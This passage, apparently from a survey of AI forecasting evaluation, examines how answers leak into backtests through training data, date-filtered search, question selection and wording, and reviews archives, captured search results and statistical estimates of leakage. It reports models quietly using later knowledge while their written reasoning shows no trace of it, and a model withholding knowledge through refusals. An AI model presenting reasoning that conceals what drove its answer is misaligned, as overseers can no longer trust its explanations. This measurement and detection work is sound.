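Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users that a model may be unreliable on later events, but they don't promise that its training data contain nothing newer. Models are usually trained first on a huge mass of text and then on smaller collections, such as people's ratings of the model's answers. The cutoff may apply only to the first stage.

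Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 by asking when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. The model answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and place, November 15 in San Francisco, although officials didn't announce the meeting until November 8. This isn't conclusive, since newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the date. Later information can also reach a model through the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation, even if the training data stop on time. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

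Researchers can also estimate a model's training cutoff from its answers. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on a certain day. It scores each model's answers from 0 to 2, orders them by the date of the event, and uses a statistical method to find the dates at which the average score drops.

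| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Dates at which its score dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
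| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |

Most models' knowledge declined before their stated cutoffs, which does not harm a backtest. GPT-3.5 Turbo is more worrying because it still answered some questions about events seven months after its stated cutoff. The method also detects only large drops in knowledge, so it could miss a single headline from the month after the cutoff, which can be enough to leak an answer.

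A quiz can also put the cutoff too early. Developers train many models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, and those refusals may hide some knowledge. Models may also give an outdated answer by default, even when they know the newer one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on the 2025 reform that redrew Vietnam's administrative map. Most of the models that had learned of the reform showed it only when the question named the reform, so questions that didn't mention it would have classed them as outdated.

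Some developers don't state a training cutoff. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave inconsistent dates when asked for theirs, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The researchers therefore used the models' release in April 2025 as the cutoff and tested only on events from May to August. The release date is the safest choice if the developer doesn't change the model afterward, but it excludes usable test events from the months between the true cutoff and the release.

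Old forecasting questions can also become training data. Chandak and colleagues generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, added 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions, and used them all to train Qwen3 to forecast. They published the generated questions for others to use. A model that has trained on a question can't be fairly tested on it, and tests on related questions may also be unfair. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned who won an election, which gives it an unfair advantage on a question about who will win the primaries. Training in date order avoids this, though Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between ordered and shuffled training.

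How much this affects scores varies a lot. In the test on Polymarket questions without web search, described earlier, Li and colleagues found no sign that the Claude models benefited from having seen the outcomes. All four scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on markets that resolved by the end of 2024, slightly worse than on those that resolved after June 2025. The comparison is imperfect because three of the four models have stated or estimated cutoffs later than June 2025. But Claude Opus 4.1, whose estimated cutoff is March 2025, also did worse on the earlier markets (0.211) than on the later ones (0.183).

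One likely reason is that Polymarket has many questions about sports results and cryptocurrency prices, which a model may never memorize. The pattern was different for heavily traded markets, which were no harder for the Claude models than quiet markets among older events but were harder among newer ones, as one would expect if the models remembered some famous outcomes and had to forecast the rest.

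### What a search engine returns

Most forecasting systems search the web, and in a backtest the usual safeguard is to limit the search to pages dated before the as-of date. The filter depends on the date attached to a page, which can be wrong or stay the same while the page changes.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff date. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, generated 10 to 20 searches for each, and collected about 100 pages per question from Google, with the question's opening date as the cutoff. They repeated the searches on DuckDuckGo. A language model then rated each page from 0 (nothing useful from after the cutoff) to 4 (gave away the answer). Its ratings matched those of human annotators on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most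 disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the date limit. At least one page contained a strong clue for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one page revealed the answer for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

El Lahib and colleagues give examples of how this happens:

- A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, was still adding launches in 2023. It came up in a search limited to November 2021 for a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile.
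- An article from 2016 was clean, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- A page reported that its last update was in 2020, yet its text mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. A program that checks the dates on pages a second time would still let this one through.
- A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran up to 2025 and listed no war before 2024. The missing entry answered the question of whether there would be one.

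Databases can also leak later information when their records are revised. In 2002, Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Paleka and colleagues note that many financial databases no longer hold the original figures. A backtest set in 2000 that used one of these databases would include numbers that no investor had at the time.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how much leaked pages help by having GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 questions from 2025. The model scored 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with only clean ones, hardly better than always answering 50%. With only the pages that contained strong clues or the answer, about five per question, it scored 0.108 (lower is better). This shows that a model will use a leaked answer when it gets one, but the average effect on a whole benchmark is probably smaller. The researchers picked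 only questions with at least one page that gave away the answer, and a normal search would mix the leaked pages with dozens of clean ones, which might hide some clues.

Older questions leak more because the pages about them have had longer to change. On Google, 46% of pages contained information from after the search's date limit when that limit was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. A backtest on older events therefore tends to make a system look better for reasons unrelated to skill.

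Removing suspicious pages reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) describes an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter for later information. A language model flagged 137 of them, or 1.37%, as still containing later facts, and human reviewers confirmed every one. If a system read 20 such results per question and the leaks were spread evenly, about 24% of its questions would involve at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on the same questions, so the share would be lower, but still well above 1.37%.

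The order of search results can also leak information, even when no page contains any. Google's date filter limits which pages appear, but today's ranking system still orders them, and it reflects what has become important since. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One of the top results explained how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date except for the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A search for "Yamal" limited to early 2022 returned a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, a 14-year-old who later became a football star, among the top five results.

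As a check, Paleka and colleagues searched for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, and got ordinary results about the date. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers didn't measure how much the ranking improves forecasts. Filtering pages by their content can't remove the clue in the ranking, because the pages themselves contain nothing new. A frozen copy of the web doesn't fully remove it either if a current search engine ranks the stored pages, as in the first version of FutureSearch's backtest.

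### What the choice of question gives away

A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. Suppose that in 2021 a forecasting site asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An evaluator in 2025 might include the question in a backtest because her death in 2022 settled the answer. A "yes" could not have been confirmed until her 100th birthday in April 2026, so a system that infers that the test is taking place in 2025 can answer "no" without knowing anything about her health.

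The same reasoning works for any question that can resolve early in only one direction. A 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues includes questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have come before 2036, so the answer has to be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that answers could be deduced in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset and at least 10% of those in a 2025 dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues.

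Even 3.8% can matter when scores are close. If a system averages a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions and gets these free questions exactly right, its overall score improves by about 0.008, more than the 0.003 gap between *AIA Forecaster* and the superforecasters in the backtest described earlier. If 10% of the questions were free, the improvement would be 0.02. If every system used the shortcut equally, their ranking wouldn't change, but a comparison with human forecasters who answered before the event would be unfair.

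The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. The Queen Elizabeth question has met this condition since April 2026, but the Sudan question won't meet it for another decade.

Questions written after the event can also give away their answers. Evaluators often have a language model turn recent news articles into questions that could supposedly have been asked earlier. This produces thousands of questions with little effort, but newspapers mostly report things that happened, including details that nobody would have thought to ask about. One dataset, by Hui Dai and colleagues, includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a certain block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Any sensible forecaster would have put the probability near zero before the event, but anyone who knows that the question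 comes from a news story should put it much higher.

Paleka and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of the questions in this dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call the estimate subjective. As a more objective test, they trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions and tested it on later ones. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, when guessing would get 25%. The model could not have known the outcomes, so it was probably picking up patterns in how the news-based questions were written. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gets 50%, the same kind of model got only 55% and 59%.

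Dai and colleagues tried to balance their dataset by adding altered versions of questions that resolve the other way. This helps with the tendency toward "yes", but the questions remain oddly specific. News-based questions also leave out subjects that dropped out of the news. If a company closed early in 2025, few later articles would mention it, so the dataset would probably have no question about its revenue that autumn, although a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have asked one.

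The wording of a question sometimes contains its answer. Chandak and colleagues told their question-writing model to avoid this, yet more than 40% of the questions that passed their first checks included the answer in the title, background or resolution rules. Rewriting the text removed about 90% of these cases, and a search for the exact answer removed the rest. When they trained a model on the uncorrected questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

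### Why telling a model to ignore what it knows fails

All these problems would be easier to avoid if a model could set aside what it had learned. Evaluators could then test it on decades of past events instead of the few months after the latest cutoff. Some studies have tried this by telling a model to use only knowledge from before a certain date.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructing a model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023 works. It used nine models with stated cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025, and about 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest cutoff, so every model could have learned the outcome, and about 276 resolved after the latest one, so in principle none could. Each model answered each question three times under each of four conditions, with or without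 the instruction and with or without a request to reason step by step. If the instruction worked, a model given it should do about equally well on both groups of questions.

The models averaged a Brier score of 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, apparently without the instruction. Adding the instruction closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, probably because elections and wars get far more coverage in the training data.

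The later questions might simply have been harder, and Li, Wang and colleagues checked this in several ways. The Metaculus community, judged only on forecasts from each question's first two weeks, scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so people found them about equally difficult. The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with a stated cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a later cutoff, scored 0.136, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on events that neither model could have seen. (The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, a reminder of how loosely these dates are known.)

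The comparison between the two models is the most convincing evidence, because the 52% figure has a weakness. A forecaster who knew nothing of events after January 2023 would find 2025 harder to predict than 2023, so some of the remaining gap could come from the longer horizon. The human check doesn't rule this out, because the Metaculus forecasters answered soon after each question opened. But a longer horizon can't explain why DeepSeek did so much better than GPT-5.1 on identical questions.

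Reading a model's written reasoning didn't reveal the leak. After the instruction, more than 98% of the explanations contained no reference to later events, but the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of those events. The percentage comes from an automated check that agreed with human reviewers on 94% of a small sample. The three "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through long chains of steps before answering, referred to later events least often but had a larger remaining gap than the other six models (0.086 compared with 0.064 when asked for a direct answer).

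In one visible failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and explained that Turkey's and Hungary's parliaments had ratified the accession. Finland and Sweden had already applied by January 2023, so a high probability would have been reasonable then, but certainty would not. A similar question from after the model's cutoff was whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025. The model estimated a 67% chance from the average rate of signings, and no country signed.

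A likely explanation is that an instruction can control which facts a model mentions much more easily than it can remove their influence. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects. When a question asked directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, an earlier cutoff in the instructions changed the answer about 82.5% of the time. When the later event affected the answer but wasn't mentioned in the question, the rate was 19.2%. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them, but many models still said 2021. Forecasting questions are usually of the second kind, since an outcome has many causes and consequences that the question doesn't mention.

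The two studies reached different conclusions about reasoning models. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of these indirect questions and OpenAI's o3 on about half, far more often than models that answered immediately. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the instruction made the model switch to the other of two answers, while a Brier score also reflects whether a probability leans slightly toward the true outcome.

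Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 51% to 66%, whereas asking it to think step by step cut the rate to 25%. The best result among the three models tested was 71%. Even at that rate, nearly three in ten answers draw on the future, which makes a forecasting test unusable.

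### What live evaluation leaves open

Live evaluation, in which a system answers before the event happens, prevents all the leaks described so far. No training data or web page can contain the outcome yet, a search engine can't rank pages by their later importance, and nobody can choose questions by how they turned out. The results remain valid even if the developer misreported the model's training cutoff.

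A system can still borrow other people's forecasts, as the earlier discussion of market prices showed. These forecasts may be on the web long before the deadline, and they may also be in the training data. For example, people had been betting on Manifold since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many had explained their reasoning. A model asked that question in 2025 could repeat their view without forecasting for itself.

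An outcome can also become public before the question officially resolves. News reports often lag behind events, so a question based on an article's publication date may already have an answer. To prepare their test set, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the earliest date each answer was available. Only 64% of the questions they checked had an answer that first became available late enough for the test. Their benchmark was a backtest, but a live benchmark with questions written from the news could have the same problem.

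Some questions are partly settled by the time a system answers them. ForecastBench's conflict questions, such as the one about riots in the Philippines, cover the 30 days before the resolution date, so 23 of those days have already passed when a system forecasts seven days ahead. Suppose a country averages 30 riots a month and has already had 28 in those 23 days. Three more in the last week would put it above the average, so a system that can look up the latest count has most of the answer. Using published data is legitimate, and a human forecaster would do the same, but a high score on such a question depends more on finding the right table than on foresight. Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking only about events that begin after the deadline for answers, though they then have to wait longer for results.

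## Can leaked answers be kept out, or their effect measured?

Evaluators who can't wait for a live test can try to recreate what was public on the as-of date, so that the answers never reach the system. They can also accept that some answers will leak and estimate how much the leaks improve the score. Researchers have made good progress on controlling what a system finds when it searches, but what a model learned in training is much harder to deal with.

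### Archives that stop at the as-of date

A *frozen archive* is a fixed collection of dated documents that a system searches instead of the live web. The search tool returns only documents dated before the as-of date, so the method depends on accurate document dates.

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built an archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The software checks each item's exact creation time on every request, and later edits on Reddit don't change the stored copy. Nine models forecast 216 resolved Polymarket questions as of the day before each market closed. Searching the archive improved eight models' Brier scores, including Qwen3-32B's, which fell from 0.234 to 0.179.

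Even if the posts contain no later information, the choice of questions relied on it. To find questions that Reddit users had discussed, the researchers had a language model rate how strongly earlier posts supported the actual outcome, and they kept only the markets with a strong rating. This tends to remove questions on which Reddit was misleading, so searching probably looks more useful than it would on an ordinary set of questions.

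Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, used 18.8 million articles from CC-News, a public collection of news pages continuously copied from the web. They took each article's date from the page itself and used the date of copying only as a fallback. That is risky because, as the earlier audit of search engines showed, a page can keep its original date after someone updates it. They also screened for articles that revealed the outcome, but such screening usually misses some.

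Research tools improved the forecasts of all 12 models tested on 230 events, but all 12 still did worse than the market. On the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, the market scored 0.498 and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546. One selection rule favoured the models because it removed events where the market's probability for the actual outcome was already close to 100%, but not events where it was close to 0%.

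Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, also used CC-News, but dated each page by when it was copied. A page copied before the as-of date can't contain anything later. Their benchmark, FABench, has 287 questions with an as-of date of July 1, 2026. Its archive holds about 20.1 million news pages and the last version before that date of each of 684 Wikipedia articles. FABench ranks search results using only this archive, which Wang and colleagues note avoids the ranking leak described earlier that affected Bench to the Future, FutureSearch's series of backtests.

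An archive contains only pages that someone copied, so FABench also searches the live web. A language model reviews each page and withholds it if any of the text might have appeared after the as-of date. In the runs that used only web search, it withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. When the researchers repeated 3,087 reviews with the model set to reason for longer, only 14 of the pages that had passed turned out to contain later information. The true number could be higher, since the same model may miss the same clue twice. Today's search engine also still determines the order of the web results.

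The FABench reviewer isn't given the question or its answer. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Agentic Time Machine, whose filter is given the answer. That filter blocked an award-nominations forecast published two days before the announcement because the forecast matched the outcome. A filter like this can make a test unfairly hard, and the evidence it lets through depends on what happened later.

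Search improved the scores of all eight models that Wang and colleagues tested. The best three did slightly better than the market on 54 questions linked to Polymarket, too few to show a real advantage. The question writers could see the outcomes of some questions in this first release, so the choice of question may have leaked information even where the search results didn't.

### Saving search results before the outcome exists

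Researchers can run a search while a question is still open and save the results, instead of later reconstructing what the search would have returned. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) did this for 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, starting on September 14, 2026. It used only questions due to close within 14 days and excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90%.

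Every two days, a language model wrote up to four searches per question to find the source that would settle it, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not occur. The researchers ran these on four commercial search services, with up to two follow-up searches on any service whose results had gaps. They saved the results as *evidence states*, each containing what the services returned for one question at one time. The first release has 614 evidence states and about 131,000 search results.

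After the events, a forecasting system reads the saved states in order, without access to the web, and gives a probability at each one. It can carry notes from one state to the next. The software hides results that show the question's market price, which prevents the copying described earlier. Because every system can read the same evidence, researchers can change the model, the notes or the search service and measure the effect of each separately.

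Tao and colleagues repeated two searches for each of 60 questions after the outcomes were known, to find out what a conventional backtest would have returned. A language model that knew the outcomes then counted the questions for which the new results nearly stated the answer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also made forecasts from the date-filtered results.

| Search service | Answer revealed, no date filter | Answer revealed, date filter | Gemini's Brier score with date filter |
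|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | No suitable filter | Not tested |

With the results Tavily returned before the events, Gemini scored 0.224. The language model flagged 10% of questions even in those results, mostly because the information was already public or the model had made a mistake, so the percentages in the table are probably somewhat too high. The leaks were still large enough that a backtest with Exa's date filter would have made an ordinary forecaster look extraordinarily good.

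The filters failed for different reasons. Exa let through results with no date, which made up 61% of its total. Serper, which returns Google's results, included some pages dated after the limit. Tavily doesn't report dates, so nobody can check its filter. Many of the leaks were final sports scores, and 44 of the 60 questions were about sports and culture, so other subjects may leak less.

No model beat the market when given the saved evidence. In each question's last state, the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 (lower is better), and the market price scored 0.176. Without any evidence, the models scored between 0.258 and 0.300, worse than always answering 50%. The models were very close to the market on standard sports bets but did much worse on questions such as album sales and review scores.

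Tao and colleagues had Gemini examine 111 evidence states in which the models forecast much less accurately than the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned forecasts of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while market odds implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Gemini had access to the outcomes when judging, so it may have overestimated how easy the missing facts were to recognize beforehand.

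The search service also made a large difference. Gemini scored 0.212 with Parallel's results and 0.255 with Serper's, a gap of 0.043, while the four models differed by only 0.027 when all of them used Tavily's results. Serper accounted for most of the gap, since Gemini's scores with the other three services were within 0.006 of one another. The order of the models changed when Tao and colleagues switched from Tavily to Exa, though most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A ranking of forecasting systems that use different search services may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of their models.

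### Checking the reasons a model gives

Saved searches and archives don't affect what a model already remembers. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tried to remove leaked information from the reasoning that a model writes down. Their system, TimeSPEC, works in five steps:

1. A model searches with a date filter and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into single factual claims and looks up when each became public. It discards those from after the as-of date.
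3. If any claims failed, the model searches again for older evidence and writes a new draft.
4. The checker examines the new reasons in the same way.
5. A final step produces a forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

They also measured how much of the reasoning came from leaked claims. They weighted each claim, because some hardly affect the forecast and a simple count would be misleading. The weight is the claim's *Shapley value*, the average change in the prediction score from adding that claim, over every order in which the claims could be added. Suppose three claims have weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and only the last one is leaked. One claim in three is leaked, but the weighted leakage rate is 0.15/0.30, or 50%.

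With date-filtered search and no checking, Qwen3.5-35B had a leakage rate of 13.1% on questions that resolved before its cutoff. TimeSPEC reduced the rate to 1.8%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. On questions from after the cutoffs of all three models tested, leakage rates with date-filtered search were 17% to 19%. This leakage must have come from the search results, because the models couldn't have memorized the answers. TimeSPEC reduced these rates to between 2.7% and 4.2%, compared with at most 0.6% when the models didn't search.

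TimeSPEC is better at stopping leaks from search than leaks from memory. A model that remembers who won an election could cite only the old polls that favoured the winner, and every claim would pass the date check. The final step also uses a language model, which still has what it learned in training. Earlier tests of instructions to ignore later events had the same problem. A low leakage rate therefore doesn't mean that the forecast is free of leaked information.

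### Why a before-and-after comparison isn't enough

If leaks from memory can't be removed, an evaluator might estimate their effect by comparing a model's scores on questions about events before and after its knowledge cutoff. A model that does much better on the earlier questions seems to have memorized some answers, though it may also have had more legitimate information about those events, because its knowledge gets more out of date with every month after the cutoff.

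In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so none of the answers should have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, and four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. An evaluator who took this gap as a sign of memorized answers would have been wrong about all four.

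The stated cutoffs might have been wrong, so Zhang and Stadie repeated the test using the same period, March to July 2026, for all five models. The gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. This suggests that the original gaps depended on the length of the period the questions covered.

They also proved that collecting more scores can't solve the problem. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones (made-up figures). Leakage can't have affected the 0.20, but it may have improved the 0.15. If the model would have scored 0.15 without leakage, leakage had no effect. If it would have scored 0.22, leakage improved the score by 0.07. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and more questions would only measure the 0.15 more precisely.

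Without further assumptions, the benefit from leaked answers in this example could be anything from 0 to 0.85, because the worst possible Brier score is 1. A model is unlikely to do that badly, but even if it would score no worse than 0.25 without leaked answers, the score for always answering 50%, the benefit could still be as much as 0.10. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leaked answers either. Without them, a model might do worse on older questions, which its training data may cover less thoroughly, and leaked answers could offset this.

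### How a partial leak affects the score

A model doesn't need to remember the exact answer to benefit from leakage. Suppose that it would honestly forecast p, the outcome is y (1 or 0), and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome. The new forecast is

q = (1 − w)p + wy.

Subtracting y from both sides gives q − y = (1 − w)(p − y). The squared error is therefore (1 − w)² times what it was, and the improvement in the Brier score is

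(p − y)² − (1 − w)²(p − y)² = w(2 − w)(p − y)².

If a forecast is scored by squared error, a partial memory that moves it a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome removes w(2 − w) of the penalty. Moving halfway gives 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer, and moving 30% of the way gives 51%. For example, if an event happens and the forecast without any memory of it was 40%, the penalty is 0.36. A partial memory that raises the forecast to 70% reduces the penalty to 0.09.

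The last factor, (p − y)², is the penalty for the honest forecast, so leakage helps most on questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong. If the honest forecast had been 90% for an event that happened, moving halfway to the answer would have improved the score by only 0.0075. The percentage of questions with leaked answers is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the score.

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking answers. They gave two copies of a Qwen model the same additional training, including news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions, except that one copy's articles stated the outcomes and the other copy's did not. One article per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. With 64 articles, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

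The formula predicted most of the improvements fairly well but overestimated the improvement on the hardest questions, where the model moved only about 16% of the way to the answer, compared with about half on easier questions. The formula also assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast in the right direction, which may not hold when a model remembers an early report that turned out to be false.

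### Estimating the benefit of leakage

Zhang and Stadie adapted two methods that economists use to estimate a policy's effect. Each requires an assumption that can't be derived from the scores alone.

**Regression discontinuity** tests for a sudden change in accuracy at a model's knowledge cutoff. The model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the model does much better on questions that resolved just before the cutoff than on those that resolved just after, the gap is an estimate of how much leakage raised its accuracy.

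This estimate applies only to questions near the cutoff, and it is wrong if the stated cutoff date is wrong. It can also be too low, because reports of events in the last few weeks before the cutoff may not have reached the training data, and the result of an event just after the cutoff may already have been obvious before the cutoff.

The estimate can also be too high. In the experiment with the Qwen models, the jump was 0.052, but the average benefit per question was 0.024. One reason was that 83% of the leaked outcomes were "no", so the model learned to favour "no" on other questions. This made its forecasts worse after the cutoff, when "yes" was more common. The copy that hadn't seen the outcomes also had a jump of 0.012.

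**Difference-in-differences** compares the tested model with a *control*, a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. In a made-up example where lower scores are better, the tested model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the control scores 0.18 and 0.21 on the same questions. The tested model got worse by 0.08 and the control by 0.03, so the estimated benefit of leakage is 0.05. Adding this to the tested model's pre-cutoff score gives an adjusted score of 0.17.

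The control can be less accurate overall, but the method assumes that without leakage both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. This is hard to guarantee because the control has to be old enough not to know the outcomes, and an older model may be worse at using recent information. Its scores would then change too little between the two periods, and the method would count the tested model's legitimate knowledge as leakage. If the control instead benefits more from recent information than the tested model does, real leakage can go unnoticed.

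Zhang and Stadie's estimate of leakage in a version of Qwen3.5 depended on the control model. They found no significant leakage with GPT-5 as the control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Evaluators can check a control by comparing the two models on questions that neither could have memorized, where their scores should change in parallel. Even GPT-5 failed this check against Qwen3.5, though the mismatch probably made leakage look larger.

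Five models that had seemed to benefit from leakage showed no significant benefit after the comparison with GPT-5. But the researchers found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, with an interval from 0.057 to 0.124. They compared the model with forecasts that two older OpenAI models had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known. This is reasonable evidence of leakage, but only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. A comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump of 0.034, which wasn't significant, perhaps because those models had also seen some of the outcomes.

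The researchers also checked the method on programming problems that older models were already suspected of having memorized. GPT-4o's success rate jumped by 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jumped by 9.5 points at its cutoff.

These methods can find only large leaks. For the commercial forecasting models, the smallest effect the tests could reliably detect was about 0.05 to 0.11 in Brier score, but the four main models in ForecastGym differed by only 0.027. A test that finds no significant leakage therefore can't confirm that a close ranking is fair.

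### Choosing between live, captured and replayed tests

Live tests give the most trustworthy scores, but testing each new model means waiting for new outcomes. Capturing search results, as ForecastGym does, requires that wait only once, and other models can then be tested on the same evidence. Replaying an archive of older documents gives scores immediately.

| | Live test | Captured search results | Replayed archive |
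|---|---|---|---|
| Can searches reveal the outcome? | No | No | Yes, if documents have the wrong dates |
| Can a new model already know the outcome? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How long until the first score? | Until the events resolve | Until the events resolve | No wait |
| Can later models take the same test? | No | Yes, if their training data end before the forecasts | Yes, if their training data end before the forecasts |
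| Can each system choose its own searches? | Usually | No | Yes, within the archive |

Running the systems can cost far more than collecting the evidence. ForecastGym's 14,377 search requests cost about $130, less than a dollar per question. In Forecast-Dojo, GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $5.85 per forecast with research tools, or $3.90 when it could reuse its notes from earlier dates. At $5.85, the full evaluation of 797 forecasts, each repeated four times, would cost about $18,600. A live test with the same number of forecasts would need about as much computing, so replaying past events mainly saves time.

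Captured evidence makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't measure how well a system searches on its own. A system that would have looked up an album's sales data gets no credit for that if the saved searches didn't cover it. A replayed archive lets a system search more freely, but only within the documents that someone collected.

Captured and archived tests both go out of date as newer models learn the outcomes in training. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol but left it out of their ranking because OpenAI released it after the first ForecastGym questions had resolved. The model's score without evidence, 0.266, gave no sign that it knew the answers. Tao and colleagues recommend collecting new questions for each generation of models, which brings back some of the delay that backtesting was meant to avoid.

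## How well does AI predict the results of experiments?

Researchers decide when to run an experiment, so evaluators don't have to wait for the outcome as they would with an election or official statistics. Good predictions would also be useful to laboratories, which could spend their money on the experiments whose results they can't foresee. The best AI agents now rank experimental results better than chance, and on some kinds of question they do about as well as specialists. How impressive that is depends on what the agents could have known beforehand.

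### Three levels of secrecy

Tests differ in how well they keep the result from the system:

- Some use results that researchers published after the model's knowledge cutoff. These tests are backtests, with the leakage risks described earlier.
- Others use results that a laboratory has measured but not published. Neither training nor searching can supply these. However, the people who write the test have seen the results, which can influence which comparisons they include.
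- The strictest tests are live evaluations, which record the prediction before anyone runs the experiment.

The best-known precedent is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, held every two years since 1994. The organizers give teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have measured, or are about to measure, but haven't released. After the teams submit their predictions, assessors compare them with the measured structures. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became famous for its predictions in the 2020 round, which it couldn't have copied from published structures.

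Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, credit CASP and similar contests with establishing that the answer must stay hidden until scoring. They add that each contest covers a narrow set of properties and that the entrants are research groups applying their own established methods, so a general-purpose AI agent needs a broader test.

### Ranking laboratory results

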